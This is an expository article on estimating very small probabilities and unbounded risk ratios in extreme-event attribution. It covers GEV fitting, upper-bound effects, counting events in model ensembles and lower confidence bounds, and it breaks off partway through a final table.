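# Estimating very small probabilities and unbounded risk ratios in extreme-event attribution

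## Two probabilities and a ratio with no upper limit

Extreme-event attribution is a branch of climate science that estimates how far human-caused climate change has altered the probability or strength of a specific weather event, such as a heatwave, flood or drought. Its best-known results are ratios, such as a finding that climate change made a heatwave four times as likely. To calculate this ratio, researchers estimate how likely the event is in today's climate and how likely it would be in a climate without human influence, then divide the first probability by the second. According to the National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), confidence in the results is highest for extreme heat and cold, and lowest where observations are scarce or where small-scale processes matter most, as in thunderstorms and tornadoes.

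The ratio is also most problematic for hot extremes. Warming can make them so much more likely that their estimated probability without warming is zero or close to it, and dividing by that number gives a result that is enormous, unstable or infinite. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) reported a ratio of at least 150 for the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada.

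### A world nobody can observe

The factual world is the climate as it is. The counterfactual world is the climate as it would be without human influence but with everything else unchanged, including the sun's output and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. *Scientific Challenges in the Attribution of Harm to Human Influence on Climate* (Allen, Pall and colleagues, 2007), an article for lawyers, defends this baseline over the more obvious one, the climate before industrialisation. The pre-industrial climate has the advantage that it actually existed, but volcanic and solar activity were different then, and scientists know that climate mostly through indirect evidence such as tree rings. In practice, studies often combine the two baselines. Philip and colleagues, for instance, represented the counterfactual world by a global temperature 1.2 °C below that of 2021, which matches the average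 for 1850–1900.

Nobody has ever measured the weather in this baseline world. An epidemiologist who studies smoking can compare many smokers with many non-smokers, but climate researchers have only one world and no repeated samples of it, as Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2018) point out in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*. Weather records from a century ago are an imperfect substitute. In *Quantifying the effect of interannual ocean variability on the attribution of extreme climate events*, Risser, Stone and colleagues (2016) object both to the quality of the old data and to how well they represent a world without human influence.

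So researchers run a climate model with the greenhouse gas concentrations that people have actually produced, and again with the human contribution removed. Climate models are deterministic, so the same starting state always leads to the same weather, and a single run of each kind would give one outcome rather than a probability. Researchers therefore run the model many times for each case, from slightly different starting states. Each run produces different weather that the same climate could have brought, and the whole set, called an ensemble, serves as a repeated sample.

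### The event and its measures

No weather event repeats exactly, so the probability of a heatwave identical in every detail to a past one is close to zero in any climate. Analysts therefore choose one measurable quantity, *R*, and a threshold, *c*, and define the event as *R* going beyond *c*. For example, *R* might be the highest temperature of the year averaged over a region, and *c* the value it reached in the year of the heatwave. Choosing the quantity, region and duration requires judgement, and the result depends on these choices.

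Two probabilities follow. The yearly probability of an event at least as extreme as the one observed is p1 in the factual world and p0 in the counterfactual world. The return period is 1 divided by the yearly probability, so a 1,000-year event has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year (it does not arrive on a schedule). From p1 and p0 come the two standard measures of human influence:

- risk ratio = p1 / p0
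- fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p0/p1, or equivalently 1 − 1/(risk ratio)

Many climate papers, that of Philip and colleagues among them, write "probability ratio" for the risk ratio. The two terms mean the same thing.

A risk ratio of 1 means that human influence did not change the probability of the event. If human influence doubled the probability, the ratio is 2 and the attributable fraction is one half. Allen and colleagues explain the idea with a die loaded so that a six is twice as likely. If a six comes up, it makes sense to attribute part of the risk of rolling a six to the loading, but not to attribute three of the six dots to the loading and three to chance. It is harder to say what the fraction implies about the cause of a single event.

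Both measures are relative. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* notes that an exceedingly rare event can become twice as likely and still be exceedingly rare.

### From liability law to volunteers' computers

The method began when Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist, asked in *Liability for climate change* (Allen, 2003) whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. He proposed borrowing from epidemiology and environmental law, where harms that might have happened anyway were already a familiar problem. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, credits this article with the formula for the attributable fraction in climate work.

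The first application came a year later. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) studied mean summer temperature over a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean. They set the threshold at 1.6 °C above the 1961–1990 average, which only the summer of 2003 had exceeded since the record began in 1851. They estimated a mean attributable fraction of 0.75, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 4, and judged it very likely that human influence had at least doubled the risk. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a range of 2 to 10 for the ratio, or 50% to 90% for the fraction.

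Stott and colleagues had too few simulations to count such summers directly, so they assumed that warming had raised the average summer temperature without changing the year-to-year variability around it. That assumption was defensible for a seasonal average over half a continent, but it would not be for floods, which depend on smaller and more erratic weather systems.

In *Anthropogenic greenhouse gas contribution to flood risk in England and Wales*, Pall, Aina and colleagues (2011) did without the assumption by running thousands of simulations and counting the extreme events. They studied the autumn of 2000, the wettest in England and Wales since records began in 1766, when floods damaged nearly 10,000 properties. They ran 2,268 one-year simulations of the factual world on computers lent by members of the public. For the counterfactual world, they cut greenhouse gases to the level of 1900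 and subtracted the estimated warming from the sea surface. Since nobody knows that warming exactly, they used four versions of its geographical pattern, each at ten strengths, with between 2,070 and 2,170 runs per pattern. They fed the simulated rain into a model of river runoff and counted how often the daily runoff exceeded 0.41 mm, their estimate of the peak in autumn 2000.

In nine out of ten cases the increase in risk was more than 20%, and in two out of three it was more than 90%. These increases correspond to risk ratios above 1.2 and 1.9, or attributable fractions above 0.17 and 0.47. The range is wide, but none of the values is extreme, because floods of this kind also occurred in the counterfactual runs.

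Few people in the field expected otherwise at the time. In 2007, Allen and colleagues wrote that within a couple of decades the world was unlikely to see specific events that could not have occurred without human influence. The Pacific Northwest heatwave came in 2021, and Philip and colleagues found that it was "virtually impossible without human-caused climate change".

### What happens as p0 shrinks

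The ratio depends on how far out in the tail the threshold lies, as well as on how much the climate has warmed. In illustrative distributions of daily temperature from the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, 38 °C days make up 6% of days with climate change and 1.5% without, a ratio of 4. With the same warming, 42 °C days make up 0.19% of days with climate change and 0.013% without, a ratio of 15. With distributions of this shape, an analyst who sets the threshold at the observed value will get a larger ratio for a more extreme event.

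The table shows how the two measures change as p0 falls and p1 stays at 1 in 1,000. The last two columns repeat the calculation with one in a million added to p0, an error far too small to detect in a weather record.

| p0 | Return period without human influence | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction | Risk ratio after the error | Attributable fraction after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2,000 years | 2 | 0.5 | 1.996 | 0.499 |
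| 0.0000067 | 150,000 years | 150 | 0.993 | 130 | 0.992 |
| 0.0000001 | 10 million years | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 909 | 0.9989 |
| 0 | never occurs | infinite | 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

As the fraction approaches its limit of 1, the ratio grows without limit. The same small error that doesn't show in the first row reduces a ratio of 10,000 to about 900, and an infinite ratio to 1,000.

An error *e* in p0 changes the attributable fraction by *e*/p1, which doesn't depend on p0 and is 0.001 in every row here. The same error changes the risk ratio by roughly *e* × p1/p0², so the change grows with the inverse square of p0. (This approximation fails once *e* is as large as p0, as in the third row.) p0 is also more uncertain than p1, according to slides from the University of Oxford, because it describes the world with human influence removed.

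The fraction is steady only because it compresses every ratio from 100 to infinity into the interval between 0.99 and 1. It contains no more information about p0 than the ratio, since each converts exactly into the other, so its steadiness is not a reason to drop the ratio. Paciorek and colleagues prefer the ratio and do their calculations on its logarithm. On that scale, a doubling and a halving of the risk are equally far from zero, whereas the corresponding attributable fractions are 0.5 and −1.

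### Three meanings of a zero

The last row of the table is ambiguous. When a study reports p0 as zero or the risk ratio as infinite, the climate itself may be in any of several conditions, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

p0 may truly be zero. The counterfactual climate could then not have produced the event under any arrangement of its weather. The ratio is infinite (provided p1 is positive) as a fact about the climate, and no further data would bring it down.

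An estimate of zero describes only a sample or a fitted curve. The simplest estimate of p0 is the number of runs in which the event occurs divided by the total number of runs. If the event occurs in none, the estimate is zero, and Paciorek and colleagues note that this happens even when experts have good reason to think the true probability is positive. In the first row of the table, the true ratio is 2, but the 2,000-year event has a 37% chance of never occurring in an ensemble of 2,000 counterfactual runs. If that happens and the event occurs in the factual runs, the estimated ratio is infinite. If the event occurs in neither ensemble, the estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

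An estimated zero can also come from a fitted distribution. Researchers often fit the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a three-parameter curve for yearly maxima. For some parameter values, the curve has an upper limit. If the observed event exceeds the limit fitted for the counterfactual world, its estimated probability in that world is exactly zero.

The remaining possibility is that p0 is tiny but positive. The true ratio is then finite, though perhaps in the thousands or millions. Nobody can check it by counting events, because a return period of 10 million years is far beyond any weather record or ensemble so far. Estimating it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. A distribution with no upper limit, such as the normal distribution, always gives a positive probability, even for an event that the real climate could not have produced. Therefore, neither a finite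 nor an infinite estimate of the ratio is evidence of whether the event was possible without human influence.

Writers do not always distinguish these cases. Dessler describes events that could not have occurred in the counterfactual world as those with a probability *approximately* equal to zero, and gives their risk ratio as infinity. In the table above, a p0 of one in ten million is approximately zero by most standards, but the risk ratio is 10,000.

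### Errors that more runs can and cannot remove

Paciorek and colleagues separate two sources of error in these estimates. The first, sampling uncertainty, arises because an ensemble or a weather record contains a limited number of years, and a different set of years would have given a different count. Standard statistical methods can measure this uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows and would vanish with an infinitely large ensemble.

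The second source is the difference between the simulated climate and the real one. The inputs may be wrong, such as the estimate of how much cooler the oceans would be without human emissions. There may also be errors in the model's basic design or in the tuning of processes it represents only roughly. More runs make the estimate more precise but do not reduce these errors.

The flood study had both kinds of error. Its thousands of runs reduced the sampling uncertainty, but Pall and colleagues also had to assume that any bias in their model's floods was the same in both worlds, which they acknowledged is impossible to test. They also took the sea surface temperatures of a single year as given. Risser and colleagues warn that this common shortcut ignores the ocean's own variability, so researchers who use it probably understate the uncertainty of their results.

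Small values of p0 magnify such errors. As an example, assume that yearly maximum temperatures follow a normal distribution, with the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the factual average, so that p1 is 1 in 1,000, and that the counterfactual average is 1.2 standard deviations lower than the factual one. If the variability is the same in both worlds, as Stott and colleagues assumed for European summers, the risk ratio is about 112. If the counterfactual climate is 10% more variable, the ratio is about 21, and if it is 10% less variable, the ratio is more than 1,000. The attributable fraction stays between 0.95 and 1 in all three cases. A model with a 10% error in counterfactual variability will therefore give a risk ratio several times too high or too low, and enlarging its ensemble will narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

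## Fitting an extreme value distribution and reading off the ratio

The standard way to estimate p1 and p0 from weather records is to fit a curve to past extremes and extend it as far as the event, because a record of about a century is too short for counting 1,000-year events. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes the version used by the research group World Weather Attribution. The paper also mentions a simpler method, which is to split the record into periods and count how often the threshold was exceeded in each. Counting requires no assumption about the distribution but leaves large uncertainties. Fitting a curve reduces them but requires assumptions that largely determine the ratio for a very rare heatwave.

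### The generalised extreme value distribution

The procedure starts with one number per year, such as the highest daily temperature averaged over a region. A theorem from the first half of the twentieth century shows that the maxima of large blocks of data can converge to only one family of distributions, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, almost regardless of how the daily values are distributed. In *Changes in the distribution of observed annual maximum temperatures in Europe*, Auld, Hegerl and Papastathopoulos (2021) compare the GEV's role for maxima to the normal distribution's role for averages of many values.

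Of its three parameters, the location μ moves it up or down the temperature scale, the scale σ sets its spread, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the upper tail thins out. The probability that a year's maximum does not exceed *x* is

F(*x*) = exp{−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

and the exceedance probability is 1 − F(*x*). For ξ = 0 the formula becomes F(*x*) = exp{−exp[−(*x* − μ)/σ]}.

Solving for *x* gives the return level, the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability *p*:

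return level = μ + (σ/ξ) × {[−ln(1 − *p*)]^(−ξ) − 1}

With *p* = 0.001, this is the temperature of a 1,000-year event.

The sign of ξ separates three types of tail. If ξ is positive (the Fréchet type), the exceedance probability falls only as a power of *x*, so very large values remain fairly likely. If ξ is zero (the Gumbel type), the probability falls exponentially. If ξ is negative (the Weibull type), the tail ends at an upper bound:

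upper bound = μ − σ/ξ = μ + σ/|ξ|

For example, if a region's fit has μ = 30 °C, σ = 1.7 °C and ξ = −0.2, its upper bound is 30 + 1.7/0.2 = 38.5 °C and the 1,000-year event is 36.4 °C. The fitted distribution therefore gives a temperature of 39 °C a probability of exactly zero.

### A distribution that shifts with global temperature

A single fixed distribution cannot describe yearly maxima over a century of warming. For temperature, analysts therefore let the location move in proportion to global mean temperature *T* and keep the scale and shape constant:

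μ = *a* + *bT*

The coefficient *b* is how many degrees the region's hot extremes warm for each degree of global warming. The World Weather Attribution protocol uses a four-year running average for *T*. This is meant to remove the effect of El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so and changes weather in many regions.

The whole calculation then has five steps:

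1. Take the highest value of the chosen quantity in each year of the record.
2. Find the values of *a*, *b*, σ and ξ that make the observed maxima most probable (the method of maximum likelihood).
3. Set *T* to today's value, which fixes today's location, and calculate p1 as the probability of exceeding the threshold *c*.
4. Set *T* to its pre-industrial value, which lowers the location by Δ = *b* × global warming, and calculate p0 for the same threshold.
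5. Divide p1 by p0.

Analysts also have to decide whether to include the heatwave that prompted the study in the data. It is a real observation, but a very hot final year pulls the estimated trend upwards, and nobody would have done the study without it. In their protocol, Philip and colleagues normally leave the event out, but they reject any fit in which it would be impossible in today's climate. This keeps p1 above zero, but p0 can still be zero.

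One of the protocol's examples is the 2018 heat at De Bilt in the Netherlands, where the highest daily mean temperature of the year reached 29.7 °C and broke the record by 1.6 °C. A fit to the observations from 1901 to 2017 gave a trend two to four times the global one and a return period of very roughly 300 years in today's climate. The observed value was far above the upper bound of the fit for 1900, so p0 was zero and the risk ratio infinite. Because that result depends on several assumptions, Philip and colleagues preferred to call the event extremely unlikely around 1900.

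Observations alone show a trend but not its cause, so analysts repeat the fit with data from climate models. The observed temperature may not be a suitable threshold in a model. Jeon, Paciorek and Wehner (2016), in *Quantile-based Bias Correction and Uncertainty Quantification of Extreme Event Attribution Statements*, studied the hot summer of 2011 in the central United States, when temperatures were a record 2.467 °C above the 1961–1990 average. Summers in their climate model varied more than in reality, and an anomaly that large was not particularly rare with or without human influence. They therefore estimated the event's probability from observations, found the temperature with the same probability in the model's factual runs, and calculated p0 for that temperature in its counterfactual runs. For the 2021 heatwave, Philip and colleagues likewise used each model's 1,000-year event instead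 of the observed temperature. With this approach, p1 comes from the observations, and a model that warms by a simple shift affects the ratio only through its Δ, σ and ξ.

### Using every value above a threshold

Keeping only one value per year discards information, since a hot summer may contain several extreme days. The alternative, called peaks over threshold, uses all values above a high level *u*. The excesses over *u* approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a value exceeds *u* by more than *z*, given that it exceeds *u* at all, is

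[1 + ξ*z*/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution for the same data, while the scale σᵤ depends on the chosen level.

That level must be high enough for the theory behind the formula to apply, but low enough to leave enough values for a stable fit. Jeon and colleagues used the hottest 20% of their summers. Daily data are harder to handle because hot days come in runs and are not independent. The usual remedy is to group them into clusters and keep the highest value of each, but Meurer, Buschow and colleagues (2026), in *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe*, point out that the grouping rule is a further choice and that the clusters themselves change as the climate warms. Yearly maxima are the preferred choice for daily data in the World Weather Attribution protocol for a similar reason.

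Using a generalised Pareto distribution instead of a GEV distribution does not remove the upper bound when ξ is negative. The generalised Pareto distribution then ends at *u* + σᵤ/|ξ|, the same temperature as the bound of the corresponding GEV distribution, so either can give an infinite ratio.

### When the ratio becomes infinite

If warming only shifts the distribution, then p0 equals today's probability of an event Δ degrees hotter than the one observed. The ratio therefore compares today's probabilities at two points in the tail, *c* and *c* + Δ. It is infinite if *c* + Δ reaches or passes today's upper bound.

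The distance from the event to the bound follows from the return level formula. Write *k* for the size of a negative shape, so that ξ = −*k*, and write *y* for −ln(1 − p1), which is almost equal to p1 when the event is rare. Then

- today's upper bound = μ + σ/*k*
- the event's temperature = μ + (σ/*k*) × (1 − *y*^*k*)
- the distance between them = (σ/*k*) × *y*^*k*

The risk ratio is infinite when the shift is at least as large as this distance:

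Δ ≥ (σ/|ξ|) × [−ln(1 − p1)]^|ξ|

The location and the observed temperature have both dropped out, so the outcome depends only on how rare the event is today, how far the distribution has shifted, and the scale and shape. For smaller shifts, p0 is positive:

p0 = 1 − exp{−[*y*^*k* − *k*Δ/σ]^(1/*k*)}

The table applies these formulas to a 1,000-year event (*y* = 0.0010005) with σ = 1.7 °C and a shift of Δ = 2 °C. For ξ = 0, dividing *y* by exp(Δ/σ) = exp(2/1.7) = 3.24 gives p0. For the other rows, subtracting the third column from the second and raising the result to the power 1/*k* gives p0. The remaining correction is negligible.

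| Shape ξ | *y*^*k* | *k*Δ/σ | Difference | p0 | Risk ratio | Shift that makes the ratio infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0.000308 | 3.2 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.5012 | 0.1176 | 0.3836 | 0.0000689 | 14.5 | 8.5 °C |
| −0.2 | 0.2512 | 0.2353 | 0.0159 | 0.00000000102 | 980,000 | 2.1 °C |
| −0.3 | 0.1259 | 0.3529 | below zero | 0 | infinite | 0.7 °C |

The warming and the event's present-day rarity are the same in every row of the table, but the ratio ranges from 3.2 to infinity and the attributable fraction from 0.69 to 1. These shapes are plausible, since every row falls within the 95% intervals that Philip and colleagues obtained for the region of the 2021 heatwave, which were 1.4 to 1.9 °C for the scale and −0.5 to 0 for the shape.

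Events can also reach the bound without being exceptional. Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution*, fitted shifting GEV distributions to yearly maximum temperatures at 100 populated places around the world. The shape was negative in 91% of the fits, with a median of about −0.22, and the maxima typically warmed about 1.4 times as fast as the global average. With global warming of 1.2 °C, the maxima would shift by about 1.7 °C. If σ is also 1.7 °C and the shape is −0.22, the ratio for a 1,000-year event becomes infinite at a shift of 1.69 °C. This example combines typical values from different places with a scale from the Pacific Northwest, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that with today's warming, fits to ordinary temperature records will often put 1,000-year heat close to the point where the ratio becomes infinite.

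### Whether the upper bound is real

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the bound. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of continental France, treats it as a hard limit on the temperatures that power equipment could face. The bound rises with the location parameter as the climate warms, so some temperatures that were impossible under an earlier year's distribution become possible later.

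Krakauer considers such a sharp limit unrealistic for temperature and sea level. In one test, he generated artificial data from a GEV distribution with a negative shape parameter and added normally distributed noise, which removed the upper limit. GEV fits to samples of 100 values still gave a negative shape parameter, and therefore an upper limit that the process generating the data did not have.

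The test is a strong reason for caution. A negative fitted shape is good evidence that the tail thins out faster than exponentially over the range of the data, but weak evidence that it ends at a particular temperature. The risk ratio for a very rare event depends on whether and where the tail ends. Short records also make the shape hard to estimate.

### Why heat is affected more than rain

For heavy rain, the shape parameter is usually positive. *How extreme is extreme?* (Papalexiou, Koutsoyiannis and Makropoulos, 2013) compared four types of tail against 15,029 daily rainfall records from around the world, each 50 to 172 years long, and found that the heavier tails matched the observed extremes better. *Battle of extreme value distributions* (2013), a global survey of yearly maxima of daily rainfall, favoured the Fréchet type, which has a positive shape parameter and no upper bound.

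When the shape parameter is zero, a shift multiplies the probability of every sufficiently rare event by the same factor, exp(Δ/σ). In the example above, the factor is 3.2, even for a million-year event.

With a positive shape, the ratio falls as events become more extreme. For rare events it is approximately

{[1 + ξ(*c* + Δ − μ)/σ] / [1 + ξ(*c* − μ)/σ]}^(1/ξ)

where μ is today's location. As *c* grows, the fixed shift Δ matters less and less, and the ratio tends to 1. With ξ = 0.1 and the same scale and shift as before, it is 1.8 for a 1,000-year event and 1.3 for a million-year event. The rule that a more extreme event has a larger ratio, which holds for normal distributions, is therefore not general. For negative shapes, the question of what happens at ever higher thresholds has no answer at all, because the distribution ends, as *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with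 Bayes theorem* (2024) points out.

For rain, analysts usually assume that warming multiplies extremes by a factor *s* instead of using a pure shift, because the amount of water vapour air can hold increases roughly exponentially with temperature. In this "scale fit", the location and scale parameters both grow by the factor *s*, so their ratio stays constant. p0 then equals today's probability of an event *s* times as large. If the shape parameter ξ is positive, the risk ratio for very extreme events tends to a finite limit, *s*^(1/ξ). If warming makes extremes 17% heavier, the limit is 4.8 for ξ = 0.1 and 2.2 for ξ = 0.2.

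The figure of 17% comes from a study of the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016, which the World Weather Attribution protocol uses as an example. The researchers fitted a GEV distribution to three-day rainfall at 19 stations with at least 80 years of data. They estimated a return period of about 500 years and a risk ratio of 2.8, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 3.8. By these estimates, the Louisiana rain was rarer in the climate of its time than the heat at De Bilt, but its risk ratio was modest and had a usable interval, whereas the ratio for De Bilt was infinite.

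Rainfall studies can also have this problem, because a fit to a short record can have a negative shape parameter by chance. Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution*, simulated rainfall records like those for Storm Boris, which flooded parts of central Europe in September 2024. The estimated ratio was rarely infinite, but the upper confidence limit from the combined observational records was infinite in 39.2% of the simulations.

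### What the assumptions do to the ratio

The shifting fit assumes that warming moves the distribution in proportion to global temperature, that the scale and shape stay constant, and that all yearly maxima come from one population. The next table shows what happens when one of these assumptions is wrong. It starts from the row with ξ = −0.2 in the earlier table and changes one thing at a time, keeping the event and today's distribution the same unless stated otherwise.

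| Change | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 980,000 |
| Shift of 1.9 °C instead of 2 °C | 61,000 |
| Shift of 2.1 °C instead of 2 °C | 800 million |
| Scale 10% larger in the counterfactual world | 77 |
| Scale 10% smaller in the counterfactual world | infinite |
| Shape of −0.15 in the counterfactual world | 7.6 |
| Shape of −0.25 in the counterfactual world | infinite |
| A separate cause adds 1 in 100,000 to both p1 and p0 | 101 |

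The attributable fraction is at least 0.87 in every row. An analyst using any of these variants could defend the conclusion that warming made the event several times as likely, but not the figure of 980,000.

The size of the shift depends on the coefficient *b*, and global temperature is an imperfect measure of human influence. Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023), in *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, applied the same kind of fit to a climate simulation with no human influence. They still found values of *b* well above zero for heat extremes in Australia, because natural variations such as El Niño affect both local heat and global temperature, and averaging over four years does not fully remove them. An analyst who attributed such a value to human emissions would report a shift that had not happened. The objection applies to the fit to observations, and Sherman and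 colleagues acknowledge that World Weather Attribution also requires evidence from climate models before it makes a statement. Even so, the table shows that an error of 0.1 °C in the shift can change the ratio by a factor of more than ten.

Other human activities can also bias the fit. In India, irrigation and air pollution have affected extreme heat as much as global warming has, according to the protocol. Even where these effects are small, extreme heat may not increase linearly with global warming. If dry soils or other feedbacks make the hottest days warm faster than moderately hot ones, a fit based mostly on moderate years will underestimate the shift in the far tail and therefore the ratio.

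Evidence that the scale stays constant is mixed. The protocol cites studies with large ensembles of simulations in which the assumption of a simple shift held well. But across about 12,000 locations in Europe from 1950 to 2018, Auld and colleagues found that a model with a changing scale performed slightly better than one with a constant scale. The scale had decreased at 61% of locations and increased at 39%. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) also reports a scale that appears to decrease with warming in its study region. A more variable counterfactual climate means a lower ratio, so a fit that only shifts the distribution overstates the ratio where the scale has decreased and understates it where the scale has increased.

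Auld and colleagues obtained a mean risk ratio of 17.1 with a changing scale and 18.8 with a constant one, so the choice made little difference to their average result. They had defined the event as the 100-year temperature of the 1950 climate, which fixes the denominator at 0.01 and limits the ratio to 100. Their result is reassuring for moderately rare events, but it does not apply to a threshold near the upper bound, where a 10% change in scale can reduce the ratio from 980,000 to 77.

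The assumption of a constant shape is somewhat better supported, at least in Europe. Meurer and colleagues compared climate simulations with and without human influence and found a general shift towards higher temperatures but no reliable change in the shape of the distribution. However, the ratio is very sensitive to the shape. In the example, a change in shape from −0.2 to −0.15 is enough to reduce the ratio to 7.6, and a change of that size would be hard to detect in a century of data.

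A GEV fit uses ordinary annual maxima to estimate the probability of an exceptional one, which makes sense only if both come from a single population, meaning that the same weather processes produce them. Otto, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution*, warn that unprecedented events may have different physical causes and so appear to come from a different distribution. Philip and colleagues raised this possibility for the 2021 heatwave but assumed in their analysis that it was a very unlikely event from the usual population.

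If the assumption is false, the error can go in either direction. If a rare combination of weather could also have produced the event in a cooler climate, p0 has a lower bound above zero, and the last row of the table shows how even a tiny bound limits the ratio. A mechanism that operates only in a warmer climate adds to p1 alone, so the fit underestimates the true ratio. It is hard to distinguish the two cases from a record that contains only one such event. Otto and colleagues note that estimates of the change in intensity are typically more robust than estimates of probability for such events. In a shifting fit, the change in intensity is Δ, which is finite even when the ratio is infinite.

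## Counting events in simulations when the counterfactual count is zero

Counting events in simulations, as Pall and colleagues did for the floods of 2000, requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. But for a very rare event, the counterfactual count is often zero, which makes the estimated risk ratio infinite. A zero count still puts an upper limit on p0 and, combined with the factual count, a lower limit on the ratio.

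### Estimating both probabilities by counting

If the event occurs in *a* of *n* factual runs and *b* of *n* counterfactual runs, the estimated risk ratio is *a*/*b*. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026) still uses this method, counting the members above a heatwave threshold in two temperature ensembles that have the same atmospheric circulation but different levels of warming.

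Counting also works for events that are common in one of the two worlds, where extreme value theory does not apply. But it discards most of the data, since it treats a run that missed the threshold by 0.1 °C the same as one that missed it by 5 °C.

When both counts are positive, a standard formula gives the uncertainty. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*)

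and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate on the logarithmic scale. With 129 factual and 3 counterfactual events in 400 runs each, the ratio is 43, the standard error is 0.58 and the interval runs from 17 to 112. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the three counterfactual events, so more factual runs would barely narrow it. If *b* is zero, the formula requires a division by zero and gives no interval at all.

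### The rule of three

Suppose that the event has a yearly probability p0 in the counterfactual world and that the *n* simulated years are independent. The probability that none of them contains the event is

(1 − p0)^*n* ≈ exp(−*n* × p0)

The 95% upper limit is the value of p0 at which this probability falls to 5%. Since −ln(0.05) = 2.996, the limit is almost exactly 3/*n*. With any larger p0, at least 95% of such ensembles would contain the event.

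This result is known as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975, and drug regulators require companies to use it for side effects that did not occur in their trials. Treating the limit as an estimate of the risk can make a side effect look more frequent than it is. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 against the opposite mistake of taking the risk to be zero.

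We can learn little about a very rare event from an ensemble in which it never occurs, as the 2021 heatwave shows. Philip and colleagues used several models, including CAM5.1, which supplied 3,823 counterfactual years. They fitted a distribution to the simulated maxima instead of counting events. If they had counted events and found none, they could have concluded only that the event was rarer than about once in 1,270 years without human influence. For an event with a return period of 1,000 years today, that implies a risk ratio of at least 1.27.

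To show a ratio of at least *R* for an event of known probability p1, researchers need about 3*R*/p1 event-free counterfactual years. For a 1,000-year event, that means 6,000 years for a ratio of 2 and 450,000 years for a ratio of 150, which is more than a hundred times the size of the CAM5.1 ensemble. Some methods of simulating rare events take less computing than running a model for longer, but plain counting cannot support a ratio this large with ensembles of a few thousand years.

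The rule also assumes independent years. CAM5.1 simulates the atmosphere and land over prescribed sea surface temperatures, and its 3,823 years came from 89 simulations, so many of those years share the same ocean conditions. Paciorek and colleagues illustrate the effect with rainfall in Texas from 1997 to 2013, using at least 100 runs of each year. They estimated that human influence had doubled the probability of a dry growing season. A formula that ignored the differences between years gave a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.6. Methods that also allowed for the small number of years gave lower limits between 1.2 and 1.4 and upper limits between 2.8 and 3.1. Similarly, if runs share ocean conditions, 3/*n* will usually be too low an upper limit on the long-run probability.

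### A lower bound on the ratio

Jeon and colleagues argue that a lower bound on the risk ratio is more relevant to an attribution statement than a best estimate, because it reflects both the ratio's size and its uncertainty. To derive one, suppose there are equal numbers of factual and counterfactual runs, and the event occurs in *k* factual runs and no counterfactual runs.

Only the ratio of p1 to p0 matters, but both probabilities are unknown. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, describe a solution to this problem that dates back to 1940 and that particle physicists also use. If events are rare, the two counts follow independent Poisson distributions, and the probability of any pair of counts is the probability of the total number of events multiplied by the probability that this total splits between the two samples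 in the observed way. The second factor depends only on the ratio, so analysts can treat the total as given and study only the split.

Write *r* for the risk ratio. Each event then falls in the factual ensemble with probability

*q* = p1/(p1 + p0) = *r*/(1 + *r*), so that *r* = *q*/(1 − *q*)

The probability that all *k* events fall in the factual ensemble is *q*^*k*. The 95% lower bound is the ratio at which this probability equals 5%:

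*q* = 0.05^(1/*k*)

With 10 events, *q* is 0.741 and the bound is 0.741/0.259 = 2.9. For large *k*, *q* is close to 1 − 3/*k* and the bound is close to *k*/3. The rule of three also gives *k*/3, as the ratio of the estimated p1, *k*/*n*, to the upper limit for p0, 3/*n*.

This derivation is an example of test inversion. The analyst tests each possible value of the ratio against the data and keeps the values that are not rejected. The smallest of these is the lower bound. Different tests give different bounds from the same data.

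The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the data are under a proposed ratio with how probable they are under the best-fitting one. It rejects the proposed ratio if twice the logarithm of the quotient exceeds a cutoff, which is 2.706 for a one-sided 95% bound. With *k* events against none, the best-fitting *q* is 1, which gives the observed split a probability of 1, while any other *q* gives it a probability of *q*^*k*. Setting −2*k* × ln(*q*) equal to 2.706 gives

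*q* = exp(−2.706/(2*k*))

For large *k*, this bound is about *k*/1.35, more than twice the exact one.

Koopman's method inverts Pearson's chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts are from those expected under the proposed ratio. When events are rare and the counterfactual count is zero, it gives a bound of about *k*/2.7. The mid-P method changes the exact calculation by counting only half the probability of the observed result, so *q* = 0.1^(1/*k*). Cousins and colleagues found that this method has excellent average coverage for ratios of this kind.

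| Factual events *k* (none counterfactual) | Exact bound | Mid-P | Koopman | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
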